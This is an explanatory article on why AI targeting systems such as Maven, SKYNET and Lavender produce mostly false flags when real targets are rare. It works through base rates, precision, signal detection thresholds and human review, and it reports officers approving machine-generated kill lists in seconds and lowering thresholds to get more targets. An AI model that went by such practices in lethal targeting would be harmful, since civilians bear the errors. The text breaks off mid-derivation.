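# Decision Thresholds and Human Review in AI-Assisted Targeting When Real Targets Are Rare

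## How a military target is identified, and where AI enters

In AI-assisted targeting, software helps armed forces find, identify and choose what to attack. The software takes in images and signals from drones, satellites and radars, scores each object by how closely it resembles a target, and shows the high-scoring objects to a person. Someone has to set the threshold, the score above which an object counts as a target, and someone usually has to check the result before a weapon fires. Both tasks are harder when real targets are rare. Suppose a force searches an area that holds 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are mobile missile launchers. The other 9,900 are trucks, buses and a few of the force's own vehicles, none of which are lawful targets. The base rate, the share of examined objects that are lawful targets, is then 1 percent.

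### From detection to attack

In its manual on joint targeting, the U.S. Department of Defense (2018) divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The steps cover both targets that planners choose ahead of time and "dynamic" targets that turn up during operations. Staff mostly use the steps to confirm earlier decisions about a planned target, but they have to start from scratch with a dynamic one, such as a launcher that has just driven out of a shed.

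The find step might begin when a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle at the edge of a town. The manual calls this an "emerging target", something that merits a closer look. Staff may decide that it is a potential target, or that it is not a target and either discard it or enter it on a no-strike list. They may also leave it as "unknown" and keep looking.

Software does most of its sifting at this stage. The U.S. military's main targeting platform is the Maven Smart System, supplied by the data company Palantir. Its computer-vision models pick out objects in live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. The argument for automating this step is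 the volume of imagery. A satellite company's technology chief told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

Next, operators fix the object by turning more sensors on it to establish exactly where and what it is. This should produce a "positive identification" based on observed characteristics such as shape or radio emissions, which requires a good deal of judgment. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a report to the U.S. Congress on friendly fire, divides identification into smaller questions. Is the blob in the thermal sight a warm rock or a vehicle? Does the vehicle have wheels or tracks? If it has tracks, is it a tank or a personnel carrier? Who built it, and which side is using it now? Software helps by bringing the evidence together. Maven drew on 179 data sources at one U.S. command in 2024, and it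 shows them on a single map, where analysts once consulted several disconnected systems and even paper printouts. The reporter Katrina Manson describes the screen as "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Large language models now let analysts query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

Operators then track the vehicle until the attack is over. If they lose it, they generally have to fix it again, because they could mistake another vehicle for it, such as a truck that comes out from under a bridge after a launcher goes in.

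People decide whether to attack in the step that doctrine calls "target". Staff check that attacking the vehicle serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may fire. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby, choose a weapon, and get approval from whoever holds the authority. Software now assists with this step too. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes, from exercises with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, how Maven can rank the available aircraft and missile units by time to strike, distance and fuel, and send the request up the chain of command for approval. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by the time of the 2026 war, commanders could also have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

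Engaging means passing the order to a crew and carrying out the attack. The crew and its controllers are supposed to keep checking the target's identity until the engagement ends, in case something has changed. Assessing means looking at the damage and deciding whether to strike again. Klare reports that here too the software can read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

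Software now has a part in nearly every step, but its role differs. When a model labels a vehicle as a launcher, the label is a factual claim that more evidence can confirm or refute. Models that rank launchers by importance or propose a weapon treat that label as correct, so an early mistake carries through the later steps until someone goes back to the evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment made a related point about friendly fire, that correct information at any one step can break the chain of mistakes.

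There is now less time to do this. Probasco found that in the 18th Airborne Corps exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people split those decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

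### Friend, enemy or neither

Combat identification is the process of telling enemies, friendly forces, and neutrals or civilians apart before firing. American doctrine defines it as describing a detected object accurately enough to support a decision to engage. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* (Dean and Handley, 2006) quotes the British definition, which combines knowledge of the surrounding situation, identification of the particular object, and agreed tactics and procedures. The stated aims are to make weapons more effective and reduce casualties from friendly fire.

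Those stated aims don't mention civilians, but Dean and Handley, who worked at the British defense ministry's research laboratory, list harm to neutrals and civilians as a result of bad identification, alongside fratricide (an attack by a force on its own or allied personnel). They add two results that are easier to overlook. An enemy mistaken for a friend can keep maneuvering unhindered, and an object that nobody can identify may delay a whole operation. A force can keep a record of its own vehicles, but Dean and Handley observe that a commander never completely knows where the civilians are or how many there are.

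The best-known aid to combat identification is IFF, short for identification friend or foe. An interrogator, usually mounted with a radar antenna, sends coded radio pulses toward an object. If the object carries a working transponder with the right codes, the transponder sends coded pulses back. The Mark XII, which U.S. aircraft and ships used at the time of the Office of Technology Assessment's report, sends interrogations at 1.03 gigahertz and replies at 1.09. One of its modes is encrypted, which makes it harder for an enemy to trigger replies or fake them.

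A valid reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query is good evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy. The object may be a neutral with no military codes, or a friend whose transponder is broken, jammed or switched off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they had switched off their Mark XII sets on entering enemy airspace, for fear that a stray query would give them away. Where nearly every friendly aircraft has a working set, silence does rule out most friends, but it doesn't distinguish enemies from civilians, so "no reply" should be treated as "unknown".

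Picking out the enemies among these objects requires noncooperative identification, which relies on features that can be observed without the object's cooperation, such as its shape, engine or radar frequency. During the Cold War, the type of weapon was often enough because each alliance used its own. It was not enough in the 1991 Gulf War, when Syria, on the American side, had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French aircraft as France. A computer-vision model that looks for launchers is a noncooperative identifier. It does the part of the job that IFF cannot, because even if every friendly vehicle among the 10,000 answered correctly, neither the launchers nor the civilian trucks would answer.

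### The four outcomes, and what "accuracy" means

Sorting vehicles eventually requires a yes-or-no decision. Doctrine allows "unknown" as an answer while the search continues, but a weapon is either fired or not. A vehicle either is a launcher or is not, and the system either flags it as one or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Really a launcher | Not a launcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
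| **Flagged** | Hit (*a*) | False alarm (*b*) |
| **Not flagged** | Miss (*c*) | Correct rejection (*d*) |

The letters stand for the number of vehicles in each cell. The usual measures are all fractions made from them:

- The hit rate is *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of real launchers that the system flags.
- The false-alarm rate is *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of non-launchers that it flags.
- Precision is *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of flagged vehicles that really are launchers.
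- Overall accuracy is (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), the share of all calls that are right.

The hit rate is the share of real targets that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real targets. It fits the situation of a person who sees a yellow box on the screen and must decide whether to believe it, because that person knows what the system flagged but not whether it is a real target.

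People use the word "accuracy" for several of these measures, and a laboratory test can hide the difference between them. Suppose a developer tests a system on 100 launchers and 100 trucks, and it flags 90 of the launchers and 10 of the trucks. Its hit rate, precision and overall accuracy are all 90 percent, but only because the test used equal numbers of launchers and trucks. Among the 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are launchers, a system that never flags anything would be right about 9,900, so its overall accuracy would be 99 percent even though it found no launchers. Precision falls most when targets become rare, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact amount.

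A false alarm leads to a false engagement, an attack on someone or something that is not a lawful target, only if the later checks fail to stop it. A miss can come from the software, if it never flags the launcher, or from a reviewer who rejects a correct flag. The software, the reviewer and the two together each have their own table, and good results for one do not guarantee good results for the others.

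### What the person has to do

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens if nobody intervenes. A decision support system does not fire weapons itself. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition of such systems as software that offers suggestions a human expert can accept or reject, and lists Maven, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Ukraine's Delta as examples. But these systems can do more than advise. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) defines them by six functions, one of which is automating many of the steps that carry out a decision after a person makes it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM) in the Iran war, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

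Other software runs inside the weapon itself. Some weapons can find and follow a target but wait for an operator to select or approve it. American policy calls these semi-autonomous, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* covers both them and autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes the revised directive's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, which in practice fire unless someone stops them. Such weapons are not new. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems of the 1980s can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators turn that mode on.

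If an overloaded operator does not respond to a false alarm, a weapon that fires unless stopped will attack, while a decision support system or a weapon that waits for approval will not. The popular phrase "human in the loop" blurs this difference, and it is not a term of American policy. Ahead of the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive neither used the phrase nor required a human in the loop. A 2026 commentary in Just Security said that people still routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons.

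### The scale in 2026

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, showed how much targeting Maven can support. U.S. and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with its help and 13,000 by the one-month mark, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Official counts reached the second figure a little later. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) listed more than 11,000 targets in its March 28 edition, on the 29th day, and more than 13,000 in its April 6 edition, on the 38th. About 4,000 of those were dynamic targets, which appeared when aircraft were already in the air, according to a Pentagon briefing reported by Lopez (2026) in *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*. These figures count what U.S. forces struck and do not show how many objects Maven flagged or how many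 of its flags were wrong. When Al-Monitor (2026) published its account of the system, the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance.

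## Why an accurate system can be mostly wrong when real targets are rare

Suppose the system that searches the 10,000 vehicles has a hit rate of 93.3 percent and a false-alarm rate of 6.7 percent. It correctly classifies about 93 percent of launchers and about 93 percent of other vehicles, so its developer could truthfully call it 93 percent accurate. But only about 12 percent of the vehicles it flags are launchers.

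### Where the 12 percent comes from

The area holds 100 launchers and 9,900 other vehicles. The system flags about 93 of the launchers and 6.68 percent of the other vehicles, or about 661. An analyst who checks all 754 flagged vehicles will find that about 12 percent are launchers. There are about seven false alarms for every launcher found because the system wrongly flags a small share of a very large group.

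Bayes' rule gives the answer for any set of rates. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the base rate, then

precision = *hp* / [*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the share of all vehicles that are flagged launchers, and the denominator is the share of all vehicles that are flagged, rightly or wrongly. Here the fraction is 0.00933 / (0.00933 + 0.0661), or 0.124.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before the system looks at a vehicle, the odds that it is a launcher are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, *h*/*f*, which is about 14 here, so the odds become about 14 to 99. The flag is good evidence, since it makes the vehicle about 12 times as likely to be a launcher as before, but the starting probability was so low that the vehicle is still probably not a launcher.

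If the area holds only 10 launchers (a base rate of 1 in 1,000), the system finds 9 of them and raises 667 false alarms, so precision drops to 1.4 percent.

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 4,666 | 334 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 933 | 601 | 61% |
| 100 | 93 | 661 | 12% |
| 10 | 9 | 667 | 1.4% |

The system is the same in every row. The top row has an even mix of targets and non-targets, as in a laboratory test, and someone who saw only that result would not expect the results in the bottom two rows.

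Statisticians have long known this, and Cazares (2017) explains it in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* for the managers who buy detection systems for the U.S. military and homeland security. Developers judge a system by its hit rate and false-alarm rate, while operators experience its precision, the share of alarms that are real. In Cazares's invented example, a cargo scanner catches 90 of 100 bombs and raises an alarm on only 5 percent of 10,000 harmless items. Those 500 false alarms mean that only 15 percent of all alarms are real. When threats are this rare, high precision requires a false-alarm rate close to zero. In the vehicle search, with the hit rate unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 6.7 percent to 0.9 percent for half the flags to be right, and to 0.1 percent for nine in ten to be right.

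Police in Wales had this problem in 2017, when they used facial recognition on about 170,000 people around a football final in Cardiff. According to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*, the software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, and 2,297 of those matches were wrong. Its precision was 7 percent, even though it wrongly flagged fewer than 1.4 percent of the people it scanned.

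*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states that flags become unreliable once the expected number of false flags is comparable to the expected number of correct ones, and close to worthless once it is much larger. This condition makes it possible to judge a search even when nobody knows the base rate.

### SKYNET and 55 million phones

SKYNET was a U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) project that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces 20 of the agency's June 2012 slides. The analysts started from seven phones they believed couriers used. They described each phone by 80 features, such as how often it moved between cell towers and how many calls it received, and trained a classifier to find phones with similar patterns. Then they ran it on about 55 million phones.

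The analysts tested the classifier by holding back each of the seven phones in turn, training on the other six plus a sample of ordinary Pakistani phones, and checking whether the classifier could pick out the one held back. At a threshold where it missed half the couriers, the classifier had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent. The rate fell to 0.008 percent after the analysts added more phones to the training data, using phones from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

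These rates are very low, but 0.18 percent of 55 million is about 99,000, as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) pointed out. At 0.008 percent there would be 4,400 false alarms. Nobody can calculate the precision from the slides because they do not give the number of couriers in Pakistan. The classifier found only half the couriers, so for half its flags to be right, Pakistan would have needed about 198,000 couriers at the higher false-alarm rate, or 8,800 at the lower one. If it had 1,000, precision would have been 0.5 percent at the higher rate and 10 percent at the lower.

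The analysts also had a check that did not depend on the seven phones. They counted how many of the highest-scoring phones the agency was already monitoring for other reasons, and found 21 in the top 500 and 6 in the top 100. A random draw would have produced 0.64 and 0.13 on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and the ranking was far better than chance. But 21 in 500 is only a rough estimate of precision, because some of the other 479 phones may have belonged to couriers the agency did not know about, and some of the 21 may have belonged to people who were not couriers.

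According to the slides, one high-scoring phone belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. Nextgov's simpler explanation for the score is that he often traveled to conflict areas to report. A classifier that uses travel and calling patterns will have trouble separating couriers from other people whose work takes them to the same places.

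The real false-alarm rate may have been higher than the rate in the slides. Seven phones are very few to learn from or to test on, and the statistician Patrick Ball called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the algorithm, according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. However, the slides don't support the claim in that title, because they describe an experiment in finding phones to monitor and contain no record of a strike. They also give no indication that the agency meant to act on all 99,000 flags, since the analysts concentrated on the few hundred phones with the highest scores.

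### Lavender, and a tenth of what?

Lavender is an Israeli military system that holds data on people in Gaza. Its function is disputed. The most detailed account is +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023.

By their account, the software analyzed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned which features to look for from the records of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but the number depended on the threshold. A senior officer, B., said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

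About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had classified about 90 percent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. B. described spending about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm that the person was a man, because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women members. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

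The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. On a page last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organizes existing intelligence about members of armed groups. They write that it is not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, that an entry can never be the sole basis for identifying a target, and that an analyst must examine each case before an authorized officer approves it. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one.

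That last denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science center in an Israeli intelligence unit. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, he described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his team ranks the results and sets a threshold. The lecture does not show how heavily analysts later relied on such a tool or how carefully they checked it. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that it was not possible to document when and where the Israeli military used its digital tools. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) treats the +972 account as an illustration because its factual basis is debated.

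If the account is right, it matters a great deal whether "10 percent" is the share of flagged people who were not militants or the share of non-militants whom the system flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that the two groups had 40,000 members in Gaza, leaving 2.26 million non-members.

| | 10% of the flagged were non-members | 10% of all non-members were flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms | 3,700 | 226,000 |
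| Correct flags | 33,300 | 36,000 (at a 90% hit rate) |
| Total flagged | 37,000 | 262,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 14% |

The +972 account supports the left-hand column, because staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already selected and so measured precision. Ynetnews, relaying the Guardian's reporting, likewise describes a random check of the system's predictions. The right-hand column also doesn't fit the size of the list, because it has six times as many false alarms as the list had names. Even if the system had scored only adult men, perhaps a quarter of the population, a 10 percent false-alarm rate would have produced more than 50,000 false flags.

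Commentators have sometimes confused the two rates. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* refers to a "10% false positive rate", which strictly means that a tenth of all non-members were wrongly flagged. A legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point takes the figure to mean that thousands of the 37,000 people flagged may have been civilians, which matches how the staff reportedly measured it.

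A precision of 90 percent would mean that Lavender had largely overcome the rarity of its targets. With 40,000 members among 2.3 million people, the base rate is below 2 percent, so Lavender would have needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.16 percent while missing only a sixth of the members. SKYNET reached roughly that false-alarm rate when it missed half its couriers. Lavender could have done better with much richer data, but there are good reasons to doubt that 90 percent of the attacks were on the right person.

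The error rate depends on how "militant" is defined. Brianna Rosen, a former U.S. National Security Council official, told Responsible Statecraft that the true error could be much greater than 10 percent, depending on whom Israel classified as Hamas militants. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some of these people as correct flags.

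The sample also represents only the list the staff drew it from. B. said that when officers lowered the threshold, the system included more police and civil defense workers.

Finally, an attack can hit the wrong person even when the system has correctly named a militant. Wolf distinguishes between deciding which class of people may lawfully be attacked, classifying each individual, and finding that individual. The system classified people partly by their phones, and the officers said that people in Gaza often gave their phones to relatives or lost them. If 90 percent of the names were right, 90 percent of the phones were still with their owners, and the two kinds of error were unrelated, 81 percent of the attacks would be on a militant. These percentages do not include the family members and neighbors whom an attack on a home would kill.

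### Why nobody knows the base rate

The right base rate to use in Bayes' rule depends on which group a vehicle is compared with. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are in the desert, including 80 launchers, and the other 9,000 are in and around towns, including 20 launchers. The overall base rate is still 1 percent, and the system raises the same 754 flags. In the desert it flags about 75 launchers and 61 other vehicles, a precision of 55 percent, while in the towns it flags about 19 launchers and 600 other vehicles, a precision of 3 percent. An analyst who applies the average of 12 percent everywhere will trust the system too little in the desert and far too much in the towns, where mistakes are most likely to kill civilians.

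The base rate for a flagged truck depends on which class of vehicles it is counted in, a difficulty philosophers and statisticians call the reference-class problem. The same truck could be counted among all vehicles in the area, vehicles in towns, or long vehicles parked near a particular warehouse at night. A narrower class is more relevant but has fewer past cases from which to estimate the base rate, and the last of these classes may have none.

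The base rate also changes during a war. If the force destroys 80 of the 100 launchers, the precision of the next search falls from 12 percent to about 3 percent, even though the system works as well as before. As a campaign succeeds, a growing share of the system's flags will be wrong unless someone raises the standard of evidence, and pressure to keep up the number of strikes makes that harder. The enemy can also move its launchers from the desert into the towns, which lowers their share of the vehicles in the desert and raises it in the towns, or build decoys, which raise the false-alarm rate.

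When targets are this rare, an analyst can estimate the base rate from the number of flags only if the false-alarm rate is known very precisely. At the 6.7 percent false-alarm rate measured in testing, the system should produce 754 flags if there are 100 launchers and 677 if there are 10. If the actual rate were 7.5 percent, the system would produce about as many flags with 10 launchers as it would with 100 at the tested rate.

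Counting how many flags were right requires ground truth, the actual identity of each object. Testers have it because they placed the launchers and trucks themselves. Cazares notes that operators do not have it in advance and suggests rough estimates from historical records or intelligence tips. Even after an attack, ground truth can be hard to obtain, because a burned-out truck may be unrecognizable and nobody inspects the thousands of vehicles the system did not flag.

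A case from Syria shows how long the uncertainty can last. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that in October 2019, during the U.S. raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home. The U.S. military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but a detector trained to find vehicles could not determine whether the people inside were hostile.

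The number of U.S. strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted remains classified, Shabibi writes, so outsiders have to rely on casualty counts. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes counts for Somalia from the monitoring group Airwars. In the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, Airwars recorded 64 alleged U.S. strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. The share of strikes with reported civilian casualties rose from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5. These numbers don't support the idea that Maven made strikes more precise, but they don't show that it made strikes less precise either, because President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, and nobody outside the military knows which strikes used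 AI.

### Does filtering solve the problem?

An intelligence officer might object that analysts do not screen whole populations, but start with places and people they already have reason to suspect. Scientific American makes this point about medicine. The disease is much more common among patients with a distinctive rash and a high fever, so a positive test for one of them is more likely to be correct.

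The objection is only partly true in practice. The SKYNET analysts deliberately did not use call chaining, the usual method of following contacts outward from known suspects. Instead, they scored every phone seen in Pakistan that had not left the region. According to +972 Magazine, Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza.

Still, the objection is correct that filtering can help a great deal. Suppose intercepted radio signals lead the force to 500 vehicles near known launch sites, and 80 of them are launchers. The base rate is now 16 percent, and the same system achieves a precision of 73 percent. But the search leaves out the other 20 launchers.

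The improvement depends on the filter being right. If the launchers left those sites last week and only 5 are still there, the base rate among the 500 falls back to 1 percent and precision to 12 percent. The analysts, believing the group is suspicious, will still treat each flag as 73 percent likely to be right. In this respect a bad filter is worse than no filter, because it leads people to trust the flags more than they should.

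A filter must also use different information from the first check. Cazares proposes sending everything the cargo scanner flags to a second, more expensive scanner, which raises precision from 15 percent to 81 percent. Precision rises this much in the example because the second scanner flags only 4 percent of the harmless items that the first wrongly flagged. In the vehicle search, a second check with the same error rates as the first but unrelated errors would leave 87 launchers and 44 other vehicles, a precision of 66 percent. But if the second check is another image model trained on similar pictures, it is likely to misidentify the same trucks. If it always agreed with the first, precision would stay at 12 percent.

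RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* recommends corroborating an identification with other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. This is sound advice as long as the other source is separate from the data the system used. If a system's score already draws on a person's phone data, the same data cannot corroborate it.

### When the detector itself gets worse

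So far, the hit rate and false-alarm rate have stayed the same while the mix of vehicles changed. A detector can also fail because these rates change, which requires a different remedy.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well in good conditions. Its developers had trained it on one sensor's slanting views of a single surface-to-surface missile. When it had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, viewing from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90 percent in the title was the confidence the algorithm assigned to its answers. Simpson attributed the low accuracy to the training data.

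The program had trouble telling missiles from other things at the new angle, so this result reflects a fall in its discriminability rather than the rarity of missiles. Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance, in standard deviations, between a detector's average scores for targets and for non-targets. The vehicle-search system has a *d′* of 3, with the threshold halfway between the two averages. If snow or a new camera angle cut *d′* to 1 and the threshold stayed halfway, the hit rate would fall to 69 percent and the false-alarm rate would rise to 31 percent. The search would then find 69 launchers among more than 3,100 flags, a precision of about 2 percent.

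Testing the system on 100 launchers and 100 trucks in the new conditions would reveal the loss of discriminability, because accuracy would drop from 93 percent to 69 percent. More training images from the new angle might fix it. The same test would not reveal the base-rate problem. More images would fix that problem only if they brought the false-alarm rate close to zero. A force that moves its system to a new country can easily have both problems.

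A confidence score can also mislead when targets are rarer in the field than in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of launchers and trucks and adjusts it so that when it reports 90 percent confidence, it is right 90 percent of the time. A 90 percent score then means that the image favors "launcher" by 9 to 1. In an area with 1 launcher for every 99 trucks, the odds after seeing the image are 9 to 99, so the vehicle is a launcher about 8 percent of the time. The classifier is working correctly, but its score is based on a mix of vehicles that doesn't match the field, and the person looking at the screen sees only "90 percent".

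Newer public figures on field performance are scarce. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The algorithms also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. These results suggest that the models had trouble telling targets from non-targets in new conditions, as in the Air Force test. The review does not explain what counted as a success or give a false-alarm rate, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how many of Maven's flags were wrong.

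## How the decision threshold is set

With its threshold halfway between the average score of launchers and the average score of other vehicles, the search system flags 93 launchers and 661 other vehicles. The force could remove most of those false alarms by raising the threshold, without changing the software, but it would then miss more launchers. Signal detection theory is the standard method for deciding where to set the threshold. In *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, McClelland (2011) writes that the theory grew out of the problem of detecting aircraft by radar in the Second World War, and recommends it to U.S. intelligence analysts. Radiologists have used it for decades.

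### Two overlapping distributions

The system gives every vehicle a score. Launchers usually score higher than trucks, but a truck with a long covered load may outscore a launcher parked under trees. A graph of the scores therefore has two overlapping humps, with the launchers' hump farther to the right.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses an invented example about eye pressure to show how two groups' scores can overlap. Healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40, and eyes with glaucoma have pressures from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will misdiagnose some healthy eyes and miss some diseased ones. Lowering the cutoff catches more glaucoma but also misdiagnoses more healthy eyes.

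In the simplest version of the theory, both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width. If the average non-launcher scores 0 and the unit is one standard deviation, the average launcher scores *d′*, which is 3 for this system. The hit rate is the share of the launchers' curve to the right of the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other curve to the right of it. For a threshold *c*,

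hit rate = Φ(*d′* − *c*) and false-alarm rate = Φ(−*c*),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. The halfway threshold is 1.5, which gives the 93.3 percent and 6.7 percent used so far.

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, from the point where the system flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. Random guessing produces a straight diagonal line, and a better detector's curve bends farther toward the top left corner, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low.

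People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen launcher scores higher than a randomly chosen other vehicle. At a *d′* of 3, the area is 0.98. The area does not depend on the base rate, so a system with an area of 0.98 can still have a precision of 12 percent when launchers are rare.

### A better detector or a stricter threshold

Anyone who knows a detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold can recover its discriminability, because under the same assumptions

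*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* is the inverse of Φ. Swets and colleagues give an illustration from mammography. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer is above 5 percent might catch 80 percent of cancers and wrongly alarm 20 percent of healthy women. At a cutoff of 2 percent, the figures might be 95 percent and 50 percent. The formula gives a *d′* of about 1.7 in one case and 1.6 in the other. The radiologist sees about equally well in both, and has only become readier to say "cancer".

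The same distinction applies to the launchers. Raising the threshold from 1.5 to about 3 cuts the false alarms from 661 to 12, but it also cuts the hits from 93 to 49. No threshold can give 93 hits with only 12 false alarms. That would take a *d′* of about 4.5, which means better sensors, better training data or another kind of evidence.

A single accuracy figure cannot separate skill at telling objects apart from the threshold for calling something a target. Air Force Times reported in 2026, citing Pentagon data published two years earlier, that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that Maven's rate falls below 30 percent in bad conditions. The analysts may be better at telling objects apart, or they may just call more things targets. Without false-alarm rates, nobody can tell how much of the gap a different threshold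 would close.

Thresholds can also shift without anyone calculating them. In May 1987 the crew of the USS Stark judged an approaching Iraqi jet not to be hostile, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders in the Persian Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm. This is a conjecture about two incidents, though experiments do show that people change their thresholds when the consequences of errors change. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) reports that people do not easily adapt their thresholds to the actual payoffs.

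### Deriving the best threshold

Suppose that *P* is the probability that a particular vehicle is a launcher, given its score and the base rate. The force can engage it or hold fire, and either choice can be right or wrong. Someone has to assign a value to each of the four outcomes:

- V_TP is the value of engaging a real launcher (a true positive).
- V_FN is the value of leaving a real launcher alone (a false negative), normally a negative number.
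- V_TN is the value of leaving a non-target alone (a true negative).
- V_FP is the value of engaging a non-target (a false positive), normally a negative number.

The expected value of engaging is *P* × V_TP + (1 − *P*) × V_FP, and the expected value of holding fire is *P* × V_FN + (1 − *P*) × V_TN. Engaging is better when its expected value is higher, which rearranges to

*P*/(1 − *P*) > (V_TN − V_FP)/(V_TP − V_FN).

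The left side is the odds that the vehicle is a launcher. By Bayes' rule, these are the odds before anyone looked, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, which is how many times more common that score is among launchers than among other vehicles. So the force should engage when the likelihood ratio is above

β* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (V_TN − V_FP)/(V_TP − V_FN).

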